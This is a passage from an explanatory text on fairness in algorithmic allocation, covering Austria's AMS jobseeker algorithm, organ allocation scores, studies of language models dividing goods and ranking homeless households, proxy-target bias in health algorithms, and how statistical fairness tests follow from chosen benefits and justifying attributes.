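But the algorithm predicted whether people would find work, not how much their chances would improve with support. If a better course raised Nora's chance from 15% to 50%, she would gain more than Milan, but a score based on her characteristics would still put her in the low group.

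The three groups also complicate the well-known complaint that the algorithm gave women lower scores. A lower score would have weakened a woman's claim to expensive support if it moved her from the middle group to the low one, but strengthened it if it moved her from the high group to the middle one. Whether the system disadvantaged women therefore depends on where the cut-offs fell as well as on the scores.

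The algorithm was poorly suited to most other grounds. It left out motivation, which might matter for responsibility, and addiction, debts and housing, which matter for need. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with each jobseeker and make the final decision.

The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. It argued that the law stated the AMS's general aims but didn't authorise this kind of profiling, and that advisers might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers could override the algorithm. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still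 attempt an extraordinary appeal.

The ruling came too late to save the project, because the AMS had already deleted everything connected with it in autumn 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head told reporters that the AMS would not revive the tool.

The courts were deciding a question of data protection, so they didn't say whether Milan or Nora should come first. The statute doesn't settle this either. According to the 2023 judgment's summary, it requires the AMS to place people in work efficiently and economically, but also to see that groups at particular risk of unemployment are offered suitable support. The first duty favours Milan and the second favours Nora. The AMS resolved this conflict itself when it directed most support to the middle group.

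### Combining grounds in organ allocation

The legislature could have told the AMS how to combine its two duties. Organ allocation has used three methods of combining grounds. A strict order ranks people by one ground and uses the others only to break ties. A minimum threshold excludes people who fall too low on one ground and ranks the rest by another. A weighted score adds up points for each ground. Three invented patients waiting for lungs show how much the method can matter.

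| Patient | Urgency (up to 25) | Expected outcome (up to 25) | Past organ donor (5 if yes) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uma | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Victor | 15 | 18 | 0 | 33 |
| Wen | 12 | 17 | 5 | 34 |

If urgency comes first in a strict order, Uma gets the lungs. If they go to the most urgent patient who scores at least 10 for expected outcome, Victor gets them. Under the weighted score, Wen gets them.

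Under a strict order, nothing can outweigh the most important ground, so a trivial difference in urgency takes priority over an enormous difference in outcome. Grouping patients into broad bands of urgency reduces this problem. A threshold avoids wasting organs on patients who would probably die anyway, but it treats someone who scores 9.9 very differently from someone who scores 10. A weighted score avoids both problems but puts everything on one scale, so someone has to defend giving five points for having donated an organ, which in this example decides between Wen and Victor.

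From 2005 to 2023, the United States ranked most patients waiting for lungs by the lung allocation score. Before rescaling to a range from 0 to 100, it was

expected days alive in the next year with a transplant − 2 × expected days alive without one.

The raw score was a patient's expected days of life with a transplant minus twice the expected days without one, which gave extra priority to people who were close to death. Suppose one patient can expect to live 50 days without a transplant and 200 days with one, and another can expect to live 150 days without and 340 days with. The second patient would gain more from a transplant, 190 days compared with 150, but the first would rank higher, with a raw score of 200 − (2 × 50) = 100 compared with 340 − (2 × 150) = 40.

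In March 2023, the US transplant network replaced this with a composite score, which started with the following weights.

| Component | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |

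Several grounds appear in this list. Urgency is a form of need, and the points for past donors reward something they did. The points for patients who are hard to match offset an unchosen disadvantage, in the spirit of equality of opportunity. The points for transport help prevent organs from deteriorating on the way and don't reflect any claim of the patient's.

A component's weight may not reflect its influence on a ranking. If most adults scored between 15 and 19 for expected survival, that component would separate them by at most four points, despite its weight of 25. The five points for past donors would then matter more whenever they applied. Finding out which ground most affects a ranking requires checking how much patients' points vary on each component.

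The United Kingdom uses all three methods to allocate livers. The sickest patients, classed as super-urgent, come first. To join the ordinary waiting list, patients normally need at least a 50% chance of living five years after a transplant. Since 2018, a transplant benefit score has ranked most adults on that list by how much longer they are expected to live over the next five years with the liver than without it.

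The five-year limit works against younger patients. Suppose a transplant would increase the time a 30-year-old lives over the next five years from 3.2 years to 4.7, and the time a 62-year-old lives from 2.2 to 4.3. The older patient gets the liver because they gain 2.1 years and the younger one gains 1.5, even though the transplant might have given the younger patient another three decades. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Arvind Narayanan and other computer scientists examined the score in 2024 and also pointed to the five-year limit.

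A longer limit would favour the young, perhaps heavily, and would depend on much less reliable predictions. The length of the forecast partly determines whether age affects a patient's claim, so it needs a moral defence as much as any weight does.

### Who should decide?

Roemer wants each society to decide democratically what it will hold people responsible for. This is attractive because voters and their representatives have to live with the result, and because expertise cannot settle how much priority the worst-off should have. But legislatures often leave competing goals unranked, as Austria's did when it listed efficiency and support for vulnerable groups. Majorities can also choose grounds that favor themselves. For example, employed voters may prefer that benefits depend on a long work record.

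Experts can estimate how long a patient will live with a new lung or whether a course will help Nora, but they have no special authority on how many points a past donor deserves. When the US transplant network designed its composite score, it therefore invited patients and members of the public, as well as clinicians, to compare the competing goals in pairs, and drew on their answers to set the weights.

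A third approach is to involve the people who run or use a system. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, did this with Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva recommends loans to lenders, and so affects which borrowers get funded. In three two-hour workshops, nine employees from five departments discussed what would make search results and personalised emails fair, and which measures Kiva should monitor.

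The employees raised concerns that comparing outcomes would miss, such as whether borrowers were represented respectfully and whether the process was consistent. They also tended to favour whichever group they worked with most closely. The workshops included no borrowers, even though borrowers' chances of a loan were at stake. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues chose employees because employees will make the decisions about the system. This is a reasonable way to choose participants for designing a dashboard, but it would be a poor reason to let employees settle who has the strongest claim to a loan.

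These approaches work best on different parts of the problem. An elected body should name the grounds and say roughly which takes priority when they conflict. Experts can then estimate the effects of each option, and the people affected are well placed to notice what both have missed. If the law doesn't set a weight and an agency has to choose one, the agency should publish its choice so that the legislature can overrule it.

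### What people think is fair

Even a perfect democratic procedure would have to deal with disagreement about principles. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), the economists Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden studied such disagreement in an experiment at a Norwegian business school. Students chose how much money to invest, and chance determined whether their investment was doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, and each proposed how to divide the pair's total earnings.

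Suppose one student invests 100 kroner, which doubles to 200, and the other invests 200, which quadruples to 800. A strict egalitarian would split the 1,000 kroner equally. A libertarian would let each keep what they earned. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for how much they invested but not for their luck, so would divide the money in proportion to the investments, giving the first student 333 kroner and the second 667.

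The students could also keep money out of self-interest, so the economists used a statistical model to separate that from the students' views about fairness. They estimated that about 44% of the students, who all attended the same school, were strict egalitarians, 38% liberal egalitarians and 18% libertarians.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) later asked about 2,000 people in the United States and Norway, who had nothing to gain themselves, to divide earnings between two workers. Americans accepted considerably more inequality than Norwegians. But people in both countries accepted more inequality when it reflected the workers' performance than when it reflected luck, and the cost of redistribution hardly affected their choices. This gives Roemer some support, since societies do seem to differ in which inequalities they consider fair.

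The information people see can also change which ground they use. Pokharel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kube and colleagues (2022), in which 458 online workers read about ten pairs of homeless households and chose one from each pair for intensive housing support. Some participants favoured households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured those at lower risk. Seeing an algorithm's predictions made people follow their preference more consistently and moved undecided participants towards the lower-risk households. So an agency that gives caseworkers a risk score may influence whom they think they should help, even if it only means to inform them.

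### Language models as allocators

Some agencies may be tempted to use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge who should get help. Even if the model is given no explicit ground, its answers will favour some people over others, and researchers have tried to find out on what basis.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest division of goods in ten cases that people had answered in an earlier study. Each model answered each case 100 times. One case has three people, three goods and five units of money, which are worth five points to anyone.

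| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good that matches their number, they have 45, 40 and 45 points. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone equal at 45, but the third person would still prefer the first good, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes this envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50 points.

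In the earlier study, 55% of people chose the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did. Across the ten cases, the models mostly chose divisions that were efficient or free of envy, and rarely chose one just because it was equal.

Some of the four models did give weight to equality. When Hosseini and Khanna let them choose from a menu of divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every case tested, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude seem to have identified an equal division as fair but often failed to find one on their own, perhaps because they handed out goods one at a time, each to whoever valued it most.

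These models are now old, but a newer test also found large differences between models and people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 judgments from 150 people who imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked each model the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the seven models in the main comparison, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, and the others ranged from 55% to 67%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would match half the time.

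Most of the models were stricter than people. In one comparison where participants knew only their own share, people found it acceptable 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33% of the time. When everyone's share was visible, the figures were 86% and 19%. Han and colleagues also analysed the reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with a standard of fairness, but when asked whether they wanted to swap, they focused mostly on their own gain. A designer could change the criterion a model applies by rephrasing the question. The test left out need and merit, so an agency can't use it to predict how a model would weigh them.

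Homelessness services have to weigh need. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models the ten pairs of households from the Kube experiment. When the models saw only the predicted outcomes, seven of them favoured the household with the lower risk of becoming homeless again. Choosing on that ground conflicts with the policy the models would be applying, since US services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first.

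In a second test, two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, ranked real households in St. Louis by comparing them two at a time. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Pokharel and colleagues ran each model twice on the same households and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, and agreement with the city's official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

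The official scores are an imperfect standard, since they were only moderately good at predicting which single adults received intensive housing support, and barely better than chance for families and young people. The models also had to choose a household for housing from a prompt that mentioned need without specifying whether it meant the greatest risk or the largest improvement. A clearer prompt might have raised agreement with the official scores, but the ambiguity is less likely to explain why the same model gave such inconsistent answers.

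The follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two kinds of consistency. A model can contradict itself within one run by putting household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If T is the number of such loops and T_max the largest number possible, its consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

For 30 households, T_max is 1,120, so a model that produces 112 loops has a ζ of 0.9. A model can produce few loops and still give a different ranking each time it runs. The study tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on emergency patients. Llama had the fewest loops on all four datasets, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

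All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than the best models of 2026. The researchers used them because confidential records could not leave the researchers' own computers. Agencies with similar rules may face the same restriction, so the results are relevant to them, but the results provide little evidence of what the strongest models could do.

An agency that wants to use a model this way should at least run both checks and tell the model which ground to apply. Neither check shows whether the model followed that instruction. A model that always favoured households with the most fluently written answers would pass both, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

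## Finding data that measure the chosen ground

An employment service that decides to give its training places to the people in greatest need still has to find a way to measure need. Its database records savings, months without work and past benefit claims, which are all related to need but not the same as it.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe this as a gap between two spaces. The construct space contains people as they really are in the respects that should matter to the decision, while the observed space contains what has been recorded about them. For example, an employer wants to know how well applicants understand the job but records their years of experience. The outcome that a model predicts can also differ from the one that matters. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a bank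 that cares about creditworthiness but records defaults.

The justifying attribute, J, belongs to the construct space, but every calculation uses the observed space. Friedler and colleagues set out two assumptions that could connect the two spaces. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that differences in the records closely match real differences between people. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are really alike, so any recorded difference between them comes from measurement. The second can also be a moral view that the decision should treat the groups as equal because their real differences have causes outside their members' control.

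Suppose two groups of university applicants average 70 and 60 on an admissions test. On the first assumption, the university should use the scores unchanged, and on the second, it should add 10 points to the lower group's scores. If badly worded questions explain half of the gap and the other half reflects a real difference, both policies are wrong by five points. The scores alone can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, but other evidence might, such as how well students with the same score later do at university. The moral version of the second assumption needs a moral argument rather than evidence of this kind.

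Statistical corrections for unfairness don't avoid this problem. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a method for balancing several fairness tests, but acknowledges that the method works on recorded values and doesn't undo harm from biased measurement.

### Predicting the wrong target

Many US health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They often use commercial algorithms to choose these patients, and the industry estimates that such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the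 55th percentile.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated that as a measure of need. The scores predicted cost accurately for both groups, since care for Black and White patients with the same score cost roughly the same. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

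This is because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for some patients to get to appointments, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices reduce the care Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the percentage of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

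The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm can only predict. The researchers therefore also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
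| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles depending on which of the three models is chosen, although all three are reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones. Someone who checked only their accuracy might therefore think the choice unimportant.

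Detecting that an algorithm's target doesn't measure the chosen ground requires a second measure of that ground. A count of chronic conditions is a much better measure of need than cost, but doctors can diagnose only the people they see. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite having more illnesses, so the count may still understate their need.

The remedy was to change only what the model predicted. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost then reduced the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%. Relying on doctors to correct the scores would have achieved much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, but would have made up 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the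 worst predicted health at each level of the original score.

Even a perfect measure of illness could be the wrong target if the chosen ground is capacity to benefit, because health systems only assume that the sickest patients gain the most from these programmes.

The same mistake can occur with other grounds. Heidari and colleagues describe a firm whose model predicts the salary that would most improve an employee's performance. The model would give a low figure for an excellent employee who would work just as well for less, although her education and experience warrant a high one. Model builders can't be expected to notice this mistake on their own. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz think the decision-maker should tell the modeller what to predict.

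### Judging a person by a group's record

England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so schools had no exam results to measure what each pupil had achieved. Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to keep grades in line with earlier years.

For most classes, the model started from the grades the school's pupils had received in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted this pattern if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had submitted.

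Suppose two schools each have 20 chemistry pupils, and 10% of pupils at the first school and 40% at the second have usually received an A or better. Without an adjustment, the model gives those grades to the top two pupils at the first school and the top eight at the second. The third-ranked pupil at the first school gets a lower grade, even if she knows more chemistry than anyone at the second. Her work affects her rank, but the grade given to that rank depends largely on the school's past results.

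A few past results are a poor guide to a school's standard, so the model gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes and used only those grades in the smallest. This favoured private school pupils, because teachers' grades tended to be generous and small classes were more common in private schools.

One can detect this failure by checking whether people with equally good individual records get different results because of their institution. An accurate overall distribution of grades doesn't rule it out, because Ofqual's model could give the right number of As nationally and still give many of them to the wrong people.

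The best remedy is to collect evidence about individuals, as an exam does. Within days, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades where the model had given lower ones. This restored judgements about individuals, but the share of grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third, which made the grades harder to compare with those from other years.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

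A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it trains a model on past loans and applies the model to everyone, it assumes that the applicants it refused would have repaid as often as similar applicants it accepted. This assumption is reasonable only if the bank's records contain everything relevant to repayment that affected its decisions.

Suppose 600 applicants look identical in the records, but half of them told the loan officer about a secure job offer, which the officer did not write down. Of those with an offer, 90% would repay, compared with 75% of the others.

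| | Job offer | No job offer | All | Would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 180 | 100 | 280 | 237 (85%) |
| Refused | 120 | 200 | 320 | 258 (81%) |

A model trained on the accepted applicants would give everyone an 85% chance of repaying, which is too high for the refused applicants as a whole. If officers asked men about job offers more often than women, the error would also differ between the sexes.

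Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, test how much missing facts could matter, though they can't recover those facts. They imagine an unrecorded yes-or-no fact that affects both the decision and the outcome. An analyst limits how strong its effects could be, varies the assumed share of each group that has it, and sees how much the conclusion changes.

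In the bank's case, a job offer triples both the odds of getting a loan and the odds of repaying it. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so going from a 75% chance to a 90% chance triples the odds from 3 to 9.) Even so, the model's estimate for the refused applicants is only four percentage points too high, so an unrecorded fact has to be quite influential to overturn a large disparity.

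A bank can also collect the missing outcomes by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it has no observed outcomes for some kinds of people, a model can only extrapolate from others. Lending to the sample gives much better evidence than a sensitivity analysis, but the bank will lose money on some of the loans, and some borrowers will default and be worse off than if it had refused them. Small loans would limit both harms.

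### Attributes that change when people are rewarded for them

A well-tailored job application used to be evidence of merit because it took work to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this changed when language models made writing easy. Their data came from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with written proposals. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long workers spent on it.

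Before language models were widespread, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less time on the better-tailored ones.

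Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that able workers tended to ask for more money, which put them at a disadvantage when employers could compare little except price. The simulation isolates the loss of this one signal, so it doesn't predict how hiring has changed overall, since employers could respond in other ways, such as by setting short tests. But it illustrates how a system can get much worse at selecting by merit while its formula stays the same.

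Selecting on an attribute that people can buy also favours those with money. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) simulates university applicants who can retake an entrance test. In one version, ability doesn't depend on wealth, but poorer applicants are less able to afford retakes. Wealthier applicants still retake the test more often and gain more from the scoring rules.

People sometimes change an attribute because it is rewarded, which is not always a problem. If applicants learn basic arithmetic because a training programme favours it, their arithmetic skill still measures merit. An attribute becomes misleading when people can improve it without improving what it stands for. One warning sign is that people with the same recorded value do worse than they used to.

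One remedy is to make cheating not worth its cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study prizes, such as places in public housing, that an authority allocates by a score people can falsify. Let α(s) be the chance of a prize for someone with score s, and c(t|s) the cost to a person whose true score is s of faking a score of t, measured as a fraction of the prize's value. Nobody gains by cheating if

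α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s) for every s and t.

The chance of a prize may therefore rise between two scores by no more than it costs to fake the difference.

Suppose a housing office scores need from 0 to 10, and faking each extra point costs a fifth of what a flat is worth to the applicant. If everyone with a score of 6 or more gets a flat, a person with a true score of 5 can get one by faking a single point. Even someone with a true score of 2 gains by faking four points. The office can prevent this by making the chance of getting a flat rise gradually with the score.

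| Score | 3 or less | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance under the cut-off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance under the gradual rule | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The drawback of the gradual rule is that some people with a score of 6 now miss out while some with a score of 4 get a flat. Perez-Richet and Skreta compare such rules with ones that tolerate some cheating to direct more prizes to the intended people. When faking a large difference is proportionately easier than faking a small one, they find that everyone who applies is better off under the best cheat-proof rule, which can lose very little accuracy. Preventing cheating also protects other people. After transplant staff in Germany manipulated the liver waiting list, organ donations fell by 20% to 40%.

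Some people can cheat more cheaply than others. If applicants with a friendly doctor could fake a point for a tenth of a flat's value, a single rule for everyone would have to raise the chance of getting a flat half as fast with each point, and need would make less difference to anyone's chances.

When people report their own needs, a cap may be enough to stop them from exaggerating. If a food bank divides its stock among local charities in proportion to what they ask for, a charity can get more by exaggerating. If the food bank instead gives each charity what it asks for up to 50 boxes, one that needs 30 has no reason to ask for more, and one that needs 80 gets 50 whether it asks for 80 or 100. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) identifies conditions under which a simple cap is the best rule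 for a planner who has to serve people one after another.

Documents are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but applicants choose which ones to submit. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) points out that a housing authority can't enforce a demand for all the evidence if it can't tell whether an application is complete. A medical certificate can show that someone is disabled, but an applicant's own papers are unlikely to show that no landlord ever evicted them. An authority that wants to give priority to people without evictions should therefore check the court records itself.

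### Adjusting for attributes that justify nothing

Analysts looking for discrimination usually compare people who are alike in other respects. If they do not adjust for a factor that justifies unequal treatment, they may find discrimination where there is none, an error called omitted-variable bias. The opposite error, included-variable bias, is to adjust for a factor that does not justify unequal treatment, which can hide a real injustice.

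Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, illustrates the second error. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

Suppose a similar firm has 100 White and 100 Black candidates, and half of each group would do the job well, whether or not they have a diploma. The firm promotes half of the candidates who have diplomas and nobody else.

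| People compared | White candidates promoted | Black candidates promoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| With a diploma | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Without a diploma | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Would do the job well | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Would not do it well | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

An analyst who adjusts for diplomas finds no disparity in promotions, but a comparison of equally capable candidates shows that White candidates are three times as likely to be promoted. Adjusting for an attribute treats it as part of J, so an analyst who adjusts for everything in the database accepts every column as a justification for unequal treatment.

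Jung and colleagues propose a method they call risk-adjusted regression for decisions with a clear, measurable aim. First, the analyst uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's "risk", the chance of the outcome that would justify the decision. Second, the analyst compares how often the groups get that decision at the same level of risk, without adjusting for anything else. The third step is the sensitivity analysis described above. With μ for risk and c for the group, the comparison uses the equation

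log odds of the decision = θ_c + g(μ).

Here g is a curve describing how decisions depend on risk, and θ_c is the remaining difference between group c and a comparison group, whose θ is zero. An attribute like the diploma can now affect the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict the relevant outcome.

Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk people they think are armed, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for White pedestrians.

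| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The usual adjustment hides most of the disparity because it includes facts such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which are weak evidence that a person is armed. Adjusting for risk increases the disparity, because the White pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians). The disparities persisted in the sensitivity analysis, which allowed for an unrecorded fact that tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon.

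The method is a clear improvement when analysts know which outcome matters and can observe it for enough people. The firm in the example never promotes anyone without a diploma, so its promotion records can't show that people without one would do the job well. Duke Power's case was easier because employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs satisfactorily.

Any mistake in choosing the target also carries over into the method's results. If an analyst applied the method to the hospital's algorithm with future cost as the risk, Black and White patients with the same risk would qualify at about the same rate, so the analyst would find no disparity even though the Black patients were sicker.

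## Turning the justifying attribute into a fairness test

Once an organisation has data on the benefit (U) and the justifying attribute (J), it can calculate whether its system satisfies fair equality of chances. Most well-known statistical fairness tests are special cases of that principle, each with its own U and J. The choice of U and J therefore determines the test, so an organisation that picks a test first is making assumptions about both, perhaps without noticing.

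### From U and J to a test

Suppose a lender regards the loan itself as the benefit, so U = D, and thinks that only being someone who would repay justifies a better chance of a loan, so J = Y. Putting D in place of U and Y in place of J in the equation for fair equality of chances gives

E(D | Y=j, G=g) = E(D | Y=j, G=g′).

The average of D is the share of people who get a loan, so the requirement becomes

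P(D=1 | Y=j, G=g) = P(D=1 | Y=j, G=g′) for j = 1 and j = 0.

The chance of getting a loan must be the same in every group among people who would repay (j = 1), and also among people who would default (j = 0). Together, these two requirements make up the fairness criterion called separation.

Loi and colleagues derived separation and sufficiency in this way. Baumann and Heitz added the two parity tests, as well as narrower tests for cases where only one value of J matters morally.

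| U | J | Test | What must match across groups | Moral assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | None | Statistical parity | Rate of favourable decisions | Everyone has an equal claim |
| D | Legitimate factors, such as qualifications | Conditional statistical parity | That rate among people with the same factors | Only these factors strengthen a claim |
| D | Y | Separation | That rate among people with the same true outcome | Only the true outcome strengthens a claim |
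| D | Y, looking only at Y=1 | True positive rate parity | That rate among people with Y=1 | As for separation, but unequal chances among people with Y=0 don't matter |
| Y | D | Sufficiency | Rate of Y=1 among people given the same decision | The outcome is the benefit, and the decision a person received determines their claim to it |
| Y | D, looking only at D=1 | Predictive parity | Rate of Y=1 among people given a favourable decision | As for sufficiency, but unequal outcomes among people with D=0 don't matter |

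Separation doesn't require the benefit to be the decision itself. Suppose that, among people who would repay, getting a loan is worth 10 and being refused is worth −1. If a share s of them get loans, their average benefit is 10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1, so two groups have the same average only if they have the same s. Baumann and colleagues show that this holds for any values, as long as the decision affects the benefit and the values are the same in every group.

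Statistical parity depends on a stronger assumption, that a loan is worth as much to someone who defaults as to someone who repays. If a loan is worth −5 to borrowers who default, two groups with equal approval rates but different default rates get different average benefits. No standard test fits this case, so the lender has to calculate each group's average benefit directly.

Heidari and colleagues had already reached similar pairings from the two formulas for equality of opportunity. The Rawlsian formula becomes separation if the true outcome represents what a person is due, and statistical parity if everyone is due the same. They derive sufficiency from the luck egalitarian formula, with the prediction representing what a person is due. They argue that a yes-or-no prediction creates only two ranks, so people with the same prediction have the same rank. But this is true only if favourable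 predictions are equally common in every group. If 1% of one group and 99% of another get a favourable prediction, the people in the middle of each group have the same rank but opposite predictions.

They also consider a test that requires predictions to be equally accurate in every group. But this test treats all errors alike, so overpaying an employee counts the same as underpaying one.

### A grader who is right two-thirds of the time

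Loi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between separation and sufficiency with an example adapted from the philosopher Long. A fallible grader marks 606 papers, 303 by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper truly deserves either an A or a B.

| | True A papers | True B papers | Correct grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhist students graded A | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Buddhist students graded B | 100 | 200 | 200 of 300 |
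| Muslim students graded A | 200 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Muslim students graded B | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 |

Two-thirds of the grades in every row are correct, so the grader satisfies sufficiency. But it fails separation about as badly as possible. Among students who wrote A papers, only 2 of 102 Buddhists got an A, compared with 200 of 201 Muslims. Among students who wrote B papers, 1 of 201 Buddhists and 100 of 102 Muslims got an A.

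If the grade is the benefit and the quality of the paper justifies it, separation is the right test, and the grading is unfair to the Buddhist students, 100 of whom wrote A papers and got Bs. Sufficiency matters to others, such as an employer who wants an A to mean the same thing whoever received it, but satisfying it does not make the grading fair to those students.

### Why the tests conflict

The grader is an extreme case, but the conflict is general. It is easiest to see with odds, here the number of people with Y=1 for each person with Y=0. In any group,

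odds of Y=1 among people given a favourable decision = odds of Y=1 in the whole group × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The true positive rate is the share of people with Y=1 who get the favourable decision, and the false positive rate is the share of people with Y=0 who get it. Separation requires both rates to be the same in every group. If the odds of Y=1 differ between groups, then under separation they must also differ between the groups' favourably decided members, which violates sufficiency.

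The city's support programme satisfied separation because it selected 50% of people with high need and 10% of people with low need in both groups. Group A had 60 people with high need and 40 with low need, so 30 of the 34 people selected (88%) had high need. Group B had 30 people with high need and 70 with low need, so 15 of the 22 selected (68%) had high need. A place in the programme was therefore a more reliable sign of high need in group A than in group B, because high need was more common in group A to begin with.

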